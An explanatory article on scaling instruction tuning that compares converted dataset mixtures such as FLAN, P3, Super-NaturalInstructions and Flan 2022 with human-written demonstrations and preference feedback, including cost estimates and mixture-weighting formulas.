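# Scaling instruction tuning: combined task datasets and human preference feedback

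## What is instruction tuning, and how can it be extended to more tasks?

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a language model carry out requests stated in ordinary language. It starts from a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A base model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be a poor assistant. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user wants.

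*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used "instruction tuning" to mean training on a collection of datasets rewritten as instructions. *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the term as a synonym for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. A wider sense, which is the useful one for comparing the two methods, also includes training on people's judgements of which answers are better.

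### Why a base model continues a request

A base model is trained to continue text, so it responds to a request with whatever would plausibly come next in a document, which is sometimes the answer but often isn't. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, the sentence "The dog runs." and an instruction to translate it into French. The model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Given instructions of this kind, it scored near zero on most tasks that require generating text.

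*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows something similar with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. They chose the request to illustrate this behavior but did not choose among the outputs. The continuation is reasonable given GPT-3's training, because a writing assignment on the web probably appears in a list of assignments more often than above a finished story.

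A base model may still be able to do the task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model after a full course of further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

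Before instruction tuning became routine, users worked around the problem by writing a request as a document whose natural continuation was the answer. They might add "Tl;dr:" after an article to get a summary, or put a few worked examples before a new case. Wei and colleagues found that the base model LaMDA-PT scored 31.5 BLEU on English-to-French translation with five worked examples in the prompt, against 11.2 with none. BLEU measures overlap in wording with a human translation, on a scale that runs to 100. The base model could therefore translate tolerably well if the user knew to include examples.

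OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concludes that this kind of training mostly "unlocks" what the base model already has, partly because the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which leaves little room for teaching new abilities. Lambert agrees when the training is light, but not for the heavy reinforcement learning that developers now apply, which can teach a model to reason at length before it answers. The models of 2021 and 2022 were trained lightly enough that the "unlocking" view fits them well enough.

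### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to do instruction tuning. It needs demonstrations, and a demonstration is a request paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, which are words or fragments of words. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

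$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the request. At each step, the model uses the request and the answer so far to assign a probability to the next token of the demonstration, and the loss grows as that probability shrinks. Lambert points out that base models train on the same loss. Instruction tuning uses different data and leaves the request's own tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to produce answers and not to predict what users will type.

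As an invented example, suppose the demonstration answers the request about the dog with "Le chien court", with each word counted as one token. If the base model gives the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.02 and the loss is about 3.9. If training raises them to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so other continuations must become less likely, and much of the decrease is in continuations like the one about the cat.

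The loss rewards matching the demonstration token by token, which is narrower than rewarding quality. When training raises the probability of a demonstrated translation, it also lowers the probability of an equally good translation that is worded differently. The loss also gives every word the same weight, regardless of how much it matters to the reader. In a summary, the word that tells the reader whether a refund went through counts no more than a word like "the".

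Ouyang and colleagues' models were already overfitting after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by loss on demonstrations held out from training. Overfitting is normally a reason to stop, but the researchers trained for 16 passes in total because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

Imitation is useful only if it carries over to requests outside the training set. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. A model trained to summarise emails may be able to summarise an email it has never seen, which is what ordinary machine learning aims for. Or a model trained on summaries, translations and trivia may be able to handle a kind of request that was not in its training. Instruction tuning aims for this second kind of generalisation, and researchers measure it by testing the model on a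 held-out task, which they exclude from training.

A task here means a kind of request with its own notion of a good answer, such as translation. Where one task ends and another begins is a matter of judgement, and it affects how hard a test on unseen tasks is. Wei and colleagues used a strict rule: they sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset in its cluster. Under a looser rule, a model trained on one set of film reviews could be counted as generalising when tested on another. Papers also count tasks differently. Zhang and colleagues describe one collection, Super-Natural Instructions, as having 1,616 tasks of 76 types, so a reported number of tasks means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

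### One complaint in three forms

Suppose a passenger whose suitcase has not arrived writes to the airline on Twitter and mentions that she has already spent two hours on hold. The agent asks for her baggage reference, and someone wants a summary of the exchange. A model can be trained on this request using an entry from an old dataset, a demonstration that a person writes for the purpose, or a choice between two answers.

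Demonstrations can also be made from the dialogue datasets that researchers have been collecting for years. TweetSumm, which *CADS* (2024) lists in a review of such datasets, has about 1,100 customer-support dialogues from Twitter, each with three summaries in people's own words and three made of sentences copied from the dialogue. Each entry has a dialogue and summaries but no request. A template, meaning a fixed wording that turns a dataset's entries into instructions, supplies the request. *Multi-Stage Pre-training Enhanced by ChatGPT for Multi-Scenario Multi-Domain Dialogue Summarization* (2023) tested ChatGPT with a suitable template: "Summarize the following dialogue into a short summary:". Adding that line before the suitcase dialogue and using the existing summary as the answer (for example, "Customer's bag is missing. Agent asks for the reference number.") turns the entry into a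 demonstration.

Wei and colleagues did this with *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019), a similar dataset of chat conversations with human-written summaries. This added very little work, since one template serves every dialogue in the set. Writing the summaries was a much larger job, but others had already done it. The model learns the annotators' idea of what a summary is. In TweetSumm, a summary is about 36 tokens long, so the two hours on hold may well be left out.

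Training examples can come from people who write the answers themselves. Ouyang and colleagues give fictional examples modelled on requests from OpenAI's customers. One contains a chat transcript and an instruction to summarise it and be sure to state any complaints the customer has. If the chat were about a missing suitcase, a contractor would write something like "The customer's suitcase did not arrive, and the agent has asked for her baggage reference. She complains about the missing bag and about spending two hours on hold." Training uses the same SFT loss as before, but the request now includes a requirement that no older dataset anticipated, and the answer meets it. Each demonstration needs one person to supply the request and another to work out what the user wanted and write a full answer.

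A comparison is a person's judgement that one answer to a request is better than another. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the exchange. One reads smoothly but falsely says the agent promised compensation. The other is clumsy, but it mentions both complaints and makes nothing up. The person picks the clumsy one. The preferred answer need not be good, or anything the person would have written. From this choice, the model can learn that an invented promise is worse than awkward prose, a trade-off that the SFT loss cannot express. Lambert likewise contrasts SFT, which works on one token at a time, with comparisons, which apply to the whole answer and also show the model what to avoid.

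A single choice between answers is ambiguous, since the person may just have liked shorter summaries. Separating the possible reasons takes many comparisons, which are used to train a reward model to score any answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. People don't write answers at this stage, but they do have to supply the request, a model that already produces answers worth comparing, guidelines on what "better" means, and the time to read closely enough to notice errors such as a mention of compensation that was never offered.

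### More tasks than anyone can list

Summarising complaints is one of many tasks that people give a language model. Ouyang and colleagues found that summaries of every sort made up 4.2% of the requests in OpenAI's comparison data, while 45.6% fell under "generation", or writing something new. Their sample requests, invented but modelled on real use, include rap lyrics on the topics of a news article, spoken directions turned into numbered navigation steps, a chatbot that answers questions with reluctant sarcasm, and a check for missing citations in the manner of a very serious professor. The customers were early users, many of them from a waiting list, so the percentages reflect use at that time. Whatever the percentages, each of these requests needs its own standard for a good answer, which makes it a separate task, and nobody listing tasks in advance would have thought of them all.

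Even for tasks on the list, examples may be expensive or may not exist, as Lou and colleagues note. Ouyang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on everything it does. Training therefore has to cover some requests and rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

Wei and colleagues judged that building a many-task training set from scratch would take too many resources, so they converted 62 public datasets into a single instruction mixture, with ten templates for each dataset. They called the resulting model FLAN. The hope behind this approach is that a model trained on enough different tasks learns to follow instructions in general. The training set would then not need to include every task, as long as it covered many varied ones.

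The other response is to start from the requests users actually send and collect preference feedback, which consists of people's comparisons or rankings of the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way, although contractors had to write the first batch of requests because few people sent plain instructions to a base model. With this approach, researchers don't have to list the tasks in advance, because users' requests determine them. People can also judge which of two rap lyrics is better without first defining what makes rap lyrics good.

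The two approaches differ in where the requests come from and in the kind of label people attach to them (demonstrations or comparisons), and either can vary without the other.

| | Answers to imitate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests from existing datasets** | FLAN | Summarisation models of 2019–2020 |
| **Requests from users or contractors** | InstructGPT before RLHF | InstructGPT after RLHF |

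The top right cell covers earlier projects that applied human preferences to public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues took their method from these projects, so preference feedback does not by itself bring in the variety of real use. The bottom left cell matters more for weighing the evidence. It covers a model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, as a first stage and as a baseline, with plain SFT on answers that contractors wrote, mostly to requests that contractors had also made up. Like FLAN, this model learned from example answers, but people wrote its requests as instructions from the start, so they are closer in style to InstructGPT's requests than to converted datasets. If InstructGPT beats a model trained on an instruction mixture, the cause could be the comparisons or the more realistic requests, and this intermediate model helps a reader tell which. It does not fully separate the two,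 because the later stages relied mainly on requests from customers and used more requests overall (33,000 for the comparisons, against about 13,000 for the demonstrations). A contractor's considered paragraph also differs from the one-word label that many old datasets supply.

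## What does it cost to write training examples by hand for every task?

The cost of writing every demonstration by hand starts as a multiplication. With $T$ tasks, $n$ examples for each task and a price $p$ for each example, it is

$$C = T \times n \times p.$$

Writing 1,000 short answers for each of 1,836 tasks would require 1,836,000 answers. At $0.50 to $1.00 each, they would cost about $0.9 to $1.8 million, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains large models.

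The 1,836 tasks are those in Flan 2022, an enlarged successor to FLAN. It holds 15 million examples, or about 8,000 per task, according to textbook pages reproduced in *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025). Writing them all by hand would cost 7.5 to 15 million dollars at the same prices. Its makers converted existing datasets instead.

The prices are less reliable than the task count. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) uses a price of 0.50 to 1.00 dollars for a human-written demonstration. That range comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which reports what the makers of three datasets said it cost to collect and check one example. The cost was about 0.50 dollars for SNLI, 0.64 for MultiNLI and close to 1.00 for ANLI. In all three, a worker reads a short text and writes a sentence that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.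 *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) estimates that writing such an example takes a minute or more, or 25 cents at 15 dollars an hour. Reading a customer's complaint, understanding the request and writing a careful summary takes longer than a minute. The 1.8 million dollars would therefore pay for one-sentence answers at 2021 prices.

### What long and expert answers cost now

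Simple labels are still cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports paying crowdworkers about £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one. Longer answers cost an hourly rate multiplied by the time they take to write, and both have risen as labs have turned to specialists.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) cites public estimates from 2023 that put annotation pay at roughly 1 to 50 dollars an hour. In job advertisements from November and early December 2026, median rates were 37 to 180 dollars an hour for medicine, 20 to 141 for law and 30 to 110 for software, depending on the platform, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys 400 dollars an hour. Averages are more useful for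 a budget, and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI labs, pays an average of 111 dollars an hour, compared with 31 for AI trainers in general.

These are the rates workers receive, and the labs pay more. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If those figures are comparable, a lab pays about a third more than the expert receives.

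凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who joined a Mercor project where each example took several hours. Several hundred people invented requests, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed each example.

Taking "several" to mean three, and guessing half an hour for a long answer that needs no special expertise, the original sum becomes:

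| Kind of example | Time and pay | Price of one (dollars) | Price of 1,836,000 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 2021 | about a minute or more, plus checking | 0.50–1.00 | 0.9–1.8 million |
| Long answer, general annotator | half an hour at 31 dollars | 15.50 | 28 million |
| Expert answer with criteria | three hours at 111 dollars | 333 | 611 million |

The last two rows leave out both review and the supplier's margin. Even so, the expert version costs over 300 times as much as the one-sentence version, with the same tasks and the same number of examples. It is also about five months of everything Mercor pays its workers. (Judging between two answers is far cheaper, at 1.30 to 1.55 dollars a time by the estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026).)

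Outsiders mostly don't know how many hand-written examples labs buy. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the makers of leading models don't usually disclose what they pay for annotation. The trade is clearly large, since Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, including dermatologists at up to $250 an hour and poets at up to $150. Many of these contractors rate or criticise a model's answers, though, so only part of the spending on experts goes to demonstrations.

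### Costs that the multiplication leaves out

Before anyone writes an example, someone has to decide that the task belongs on the list and explain to the writers what a good answer is. Afterwards someone has to throw out the bad work. Let $f$ be the fixed cost of setting up one task and $u$ the share of paid examples that are usable. Then

$$C = T \left( f + \frac{n \times p}{u} \right).$$

Suppose that defining a task and testing its guidelines takes one person three days at 400 dollars a day. Over 1,836 tasks, that adds 2.2 million dollars, more than the short answers themselves cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) provides real data for estimating $u$. Crowdworkers labelled uses of the word "they" for 40.98 dollars per 100 examples. The researchers paid every worker but kept only some workers' labels, so 100 usable examples cost 93.33 dollars, which puts $u$ at about 0.44. At that rate,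 the cost of half-hour answers rises from 28 million dollars to 65 million.

Three projects from 2023 and 2024 wrote demonstrations from scratch and published them, and their records show what the extra work involved. None paid by the example, so the labour has no per-example price.

| Project | People | Output | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (2023) | thousands of Databricks employees | 15,000 request–answer pairs | English |
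| OpenAssistant (2023) | over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 8,576 of them synthetic | 35 |
| Aya (2024) | 2,997 contributors | 204,114 request–answer pairs | 65 |

Databricks, a data software company, asked its staff of about 5,000 to write the data for its model Dolly 2.0. The first Dolly was trained on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms forbid using to train competitors, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The tasks fell into only eight categories, seven from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper and one free-form. Databricks kept the guidelines brief so that more people would finish, and it acknowledges in its notes on the dataset that this may have made the work less rigorous. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that the writers included "very few doctors, very few musicians".

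*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers from anywhere wrote far more questions than answers. Answering took careful thought and often outside research. So many people wrote opening requests that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 contained only an opening request, and only 10,968 were completed. Checking the messages also took a lot of work. Volunteers gave 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three for every message, and moderators kept a "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints against them.

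To cover languages neglected in earlier instruction data, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) spent a year recruiting fluent speakers in 119 countries for *Aya Dataset*. They started with 101 languages, but some never reached the minimum of 50 contributions. Malagasy ended up with 14,597 examples and Kurdish with 79. One person wrote all the Zulu examples and another wrote all the Sindhi ones, so a model trained on them learns a single person's idea of a good answer in each of those languages.

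The guidelines also failed to prevent a more ordinary mistake. One contributor submitted 3,684 entries in which the "request" was a piece of text and the "answer" was its continuation, which is the behaviour that instruction tuning is supposed to replace. Singh and colleagues point out that adding a line asking for a continuation would have fixed the format.

Some work also has to be done twice. Halfway through Aya, the organisers introduced a quality score and urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The final dataset includes 43,641 edited versions of pairs that contributors had already written. Better models also make old examples obsolete. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer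 them in half an hour. Customers also change plans. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She never learned whose model it was for.

### How few examples are enough?

These totals assume 1,000 examples per task, which may be far too many. When Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023, its researchers stopped collecting demonstrations at roughly 27,500. They had found that a few tens of thousands of carefully written answers gave better results than millions of examples from outside datasets, and they put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. At the prices in the table above, 27,500 answers would cost about 430,000 dollars if each took half an hour, and about 9 million dollars if each took an expert three hours.

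Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained LLaMA 65B, an earlier Meta base model, on far fewer demonstrations (1,000) and used no preference feedback. They wrote only 200 of the answers themselves. Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a story-writing forum on Reddit supplied 750, and Super-Natural Instructions supplied 50. Crowdworkers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-generated demonstrations.

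The researchers explain this with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge it needs, and instruction tuning teaches it which style and format to use. This is a strong form of the "unlocking" view. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, but training on more varied requests and better example answers did.

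None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples is a small number, but someone had to notice that dialogue was missing. The model handled some other unfamiliar requests reasonably well, failing on 20% of a sample of just 20. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model was less robust than commercial products and that writing such careful examples takes mental effort that is hard to scale.

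Later work suggests that more data keeps helping. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to 20,000 examples of one skill at a time: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving school mathematics problems. SFT on more examples kept improving performance on the skill being trained. They also cite *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, for the finding that gains from additional demonstrations follow a power law. This means that performance keeps improving, but each further gain of the same size takes a much larger increase in data.

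The two sets of results can both be right. Zhou and colleagues measured how highly people, or ChatGPT, rated answers to a broad mix of requests, and a consistent style helps a lot with such ratings. A mathematics test counts correct answers, and more training examples seem to keep raising that count. So a few good examples may be enough to show a model what kind of answer a task calls for, but training it to do a hard task well can take thousands.

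### Does the money or the list run out first?

If twenty expert answers per task were enough, writing them for 1,836 tasks would cost about $12 million instead of $611 million. Finding and defining the tasks would cost the same as before, so it would make up a larger share of the total.

The list can also get much longer. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses O*NET, a database that divides American jobs into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, and finds that 29 AI benchmarks cover 924 of those tasks. The map is about tests, not training data, and Mercor has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps because it sells expert work, but the number of tasks gives a sense of scale. Twenty expert answers for every task in the database would cost about 125 million dollars, roughly what Mercor pays its workers in a month. The largest labs could afford that, but finding enough experts may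 be hard. Mercor's chief executive says demand for its experts is three to four times what it can supply.

For a university, or for speakers of Zulu, money and labour run out long before the list of tasks is complete. A rich lab can pay for more answers to the requests already on its list, but completing the list is harder. Even a list of 18,797 entries describes only what people do at work, and an entry as broad as drafting legal documents would cover dozens of tasks with different standards. The list doesn't include writing rap lyrics about a news article. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote new requests faster than anyone could answer them, which suggests that requests are easy to collect, but the collection reflects whoever happened to write them, and there is no way to tell from it what is missing.

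## How are existing datasets combined into one instruction mixture?

Converting existing datasets avoids most of these costs because others have already paid for the examples. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote only about 620 short instructions, ten for each of the 62 datasets, and each could be used with up to 30,000 examples.

### The steps behind FLAN

The first step was to sort the datasets into the twelve clusters. Some clusters cover familiar tasks, such as translation, summarisation and answering trivia questions. Others cover tasks from language research, such as natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and coreference resolution (working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to). The clusters matter for testing and don't affect how the model learns from an example.

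Wei and colleagues then wrote a separate set of templates for each dataset, because even datasets in the same cluster need slightly different wording. For instance, one contains film reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. A typical instruction is a single sentence. For each example, a program picks one of the dataset's templates at random and fills it in.

Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. For example, a sentiment dataset labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the usual template shows a review and asks for its label. A reversed template asks for a film review, and the original review becomes the answer. This creates a second task from the same data with almost no extra work, and gives the model some practice at writing whole paragraphs, which it would not get from one-word labels.

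Wei and colleagues also added the word OPTIONS and a list of the possible answers to each classification request, to show the model which wordings it could choose from. Without the list, a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.25, "correct" 0.20, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.30 (these numbers are invented). The three wordings of agreement total 0.60, but a program that compares only "yes" with "no" will record the answer as "no".

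Because Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters, they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. Each training run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. They also left out datasets closely related to the test cluster. When they tested natural language inference, for example, they dropped the paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that mean the same thing also follow from each other.

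### How often to draw from each dataset

The datasets differ greatly in size. One of FLAN's inference datasets has 250 training examples, and part of another has 100,459. If examples are drawn in proportion to dataset size, the small dataset almost disappears from training, but if every dataset is drawn from equally often, the model sees the small one's few examples repeatedly and may memorise them.

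FLAN uses a compromise from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 models. Each dataset counts at its real size, but only up to a cap:

$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min(e_n, K)}.$$

Here $e_m$ is the number of examples in dataset $m$, $K$ is the cap, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $r_m$ is the probability that the next training example comes from dataset $m$. FLAN's cap is 3,000. In a mixture of just three datasets, it would have this effect:

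| Examples in the dataset | Share of training without a cap | Share with a cap of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 400,000 | 99.4% | 55% |

With the cap, the three datasets count as 500, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, for a total of 5,500. The largest still supplies over half of the training examples, but the smallest now supplies about 91 of every 1,000 instead of about one. However, each example in the largest dataset comes up 133 times less often than an example in either of the others. FLAN keeps at most 30,000 examples from each dataset before mixing, which would reduce that ratio to ten.

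Researchers have chosen very different caps. *ExT5* (2021) applied the same rule to 107 tasks with a cap of 300,000. With that cap, the largest dataset in the table would get 99% of the training. A high cap makes sense if the model has to do well on the large datasets themselves, which was the aim of much multi-task training before FLAN.

A low cap on the number of examples per task seems to be enough for teaching a model to follow instructions. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a Meta base model with 30 billion parameters using caps from 128 to 16,384, and with no effective cap. Every capped mixture beat the uncapped one on average. They chose 4,096, which gave the best average, but a cap of 128 came close. A model may therefore learn to follow instructions mostly from the first hundred or so examples of each task, which fits the small numbers of demonstrations that worked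 for LIMA.

### Better templates and longer instructions

FLAN's templates came from one research team. At about the same time, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) invited other researchers to write templates for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed, using a simple language with slots for the parts of each example. One template for natural language inference reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and a matching template for the answer turns the dataset's numerical labels into "yes", "maybe" or "no".

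The organisers asked for instructions that a fluent English speaker could understand without knowing the task, and they encouraged creative ones. In one, the user is an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts or P3, had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when the paper appeared. Webson and colleagues used part of it to train a model called T0. They held out four tasks at once and tested a single model on all of them, instead of training a new model for every test.

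It isn't clear how much the variety of templates matters. Wei and colleagues found that using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference, and none when the mixture had four datasets per cluster. This surprised them, since they had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to particular wordings. Webson and colleagues, by contrast, found that going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, and that adding reversed templates raised it on 9 of 11. They suggest the results differ because their templates were more varied than FLAN's. That is plausible, but the base models also differed in size and design.

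*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) uses longer instructions, averaging 57 words compared with about 8 in FLAN and 25 in P3. They are longer because each task has only one instruction, which is meant to define the task completely. Most instructions come with a few examples of correct and incorrect answers. Where possible, contributors reused the guidelines that the original dataset's annotators had followed.

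The collection has 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, contributed by 88 people, some of them students doing a class project. Some tasks came from splitting datasets into smaller jobs. For instance, workers building a question-answering dataset may paraphrase questions or rate their quality, and each of those steps can become a separate task. Contributors also invented toy tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. Other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then checked the English instructions. To stop large tasks from dominating, the organisers kept at most 6,500 examples of each.

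### Merging the collections

By 2022, researchers could combine whole collections. Iyer and colleagues merged eight of them into a set of 1,991 tasks for OPT-IML, including FLAN, P3's templates and Super-NaturalInstructions.

The collections shared much of their material. SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages, appeared in almost every one. COPA, a small dataset about causes and effects, appeared in several forms. One COPA question describes a terrorist setting off a bomb and offers two possible effects. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a paragraph explains the task and the correct answer is 1. In FLAN, the question is "What is the effect?" and the answer is "The bomb exploded." A third collection, CrossFit, lists the two effects with no instruction. Iyer and colleagues dropped duplicates from the three collections that had no proper instructions and wrote simple instructions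 for the tasks they kept. They also removed the reversed templates from FLAN and P3 because these blurred their task categories.

Google's next collection, Flan 2022, kept and extended task reversal. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Flan Collection* how it combines the original FLAN, the rest of P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with new data for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model without reversed tasks, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Performance on tasks already in the training set changed little. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra variety, and leaving reversed tasks out may have hurt OPT-IML's performance.

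Flan 2022 also mixes three formats for a request. In the zero-shot format, the model gets only the instruction. In the few-shot format, it also gets a few worked examples, usually two, three or five. In the chain-of-thought format, the answer it learns from includes the reasoning that leads to the result. Making as little as 5% of the training data few-shot improved zero-shot results considerably, and adding zero-shot examples improved few-shot results. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off from mixing formats, and earlier collections had mostly used one. The templates also vary, for example in whether the instruction comes before or after the worked examples and whether a multiple-choice question lists its options.

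A cap on each dataset does not balance a merged mixture, because a collection that splits its data into many tasks still gets a large share. In OPT-IML, Super-NaturalInstructions would have supplied 71% of the examples, and the model might have become too used to its particular format. Both teams therefore set a share for each source as well:

| Source | OPT-IML before rebalancing | OPT-IML after | Flan 2022 |
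|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 71% | 25% | 25% |
| P3 | 18% | 45% | 28% |
| FLAN | 5% | 20% | 46% |
| Other collections | 6% | 10% | about 1% |

The figure of 46% includes some of Flan 2022's new dialogue and programming tasks. The two teams had largely the same data, but their final mixtures differ a good deal. Iyer and colleagues compared ten sets of weights for the sources and chose one of the three with the best average, but some of the weights that worked well for FLAN and P3 gave much worse results on reasoning. They note that someone with a different goal should choose different weights. Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time to see how much each contributed, then set the weights by "practitioner's intuition". *PiKE* (2025) presents a more automatic method that adjusts the weights during training, using the gradients from each task, but its experiments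 mix sources of pretraining text, not instruction datasets.

### Counting the tasks

The reported task and dataset counts for these collections are hard to compare. Wei and colleagues count 62 datasets in FLAN, while Iyer and colleagues list it as 70 tasks. Iyer and colleagues also list P3's templates as covering 280 tasks, against the 177 datasets that Webson and colleagues report. Iyer and colleagues give 1,991 tasks as the total for their own collection, but the eight collections in their inventory add up to 2,207, and only 1,667 tasks remain after they filter the data and divide it into training and test sets. Longpre and colleagues give 1,836 tasks for Flan 2022 in most places and 1,873 in one.

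Some of these differences come from duplicates or from files that would not download, but most arise because a "task" can mean a dataset, one part of a dataset, or one type of question built from it with a template. Longpre and colleagues warn that the counts are estimates. They calculate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022, so the two collections are nearly the same in substance, even though OPT-IML looks larger.

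### What the old datasets leave out

Researchers can only write templates for requests whose answers are already in the dataset, so they can't ask for every complaint in the suitcase dialogue if the annotator left some out. The mixture therefore reflects the choices of the people who built the datasets, most of whom were building tests for language software.

A good test is easy to score. A program can instantly check a label or a multiple-choice answer, and it can compare a translation with a reference, but a letter or a business plan is much harder to score. FLAN therefore consists mostly of tasks that a program can score. By the researchers' own list, 23 of its 62 datasets are for translation, summarization or describing structured data, and nearly all the others require a label, a choice from a list or a short answer. No cluster is for open-ended writing, though the reversed templates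 add some. Even in the story dataset, the model chooses between two endings.

FLAN and T0 training also limited length, cutting inputs off at 1,024 tokens and answers at 256. Wei and colleagues did not test FLAN on summarisation because the average input in most summarisation datasets exceeded 1,024 tokens. T0's developers also excluded datasets that were not in English, contained programming code or required specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine.

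Adding more datasets of the same kind doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,616 tasks still lean towards English and short answers, and suggest this may reflect the tasks available in the field. As a result, the mixtures didn't match well with what people were asking commercial models to do.

### Errors, licences and overlap with tests

Conversion also carries over mistakes in the data and can add new ones. If a contributor writes a faulty conversion script, every example it produces may be wrong. *Donkii* (2023) compares earlier and later versions of Super-NaturalInstructions to find errors that contributors later corrected. At least one answer changed in 455 of the 1,613 tasks. Not every change fixed an error, but in 17 tasks all three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had been wrong. These are only the mistakes that someone noticed,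 and Super-NaturalInstructions was reviewed unusually carefully, so other mixtures probably contain more.

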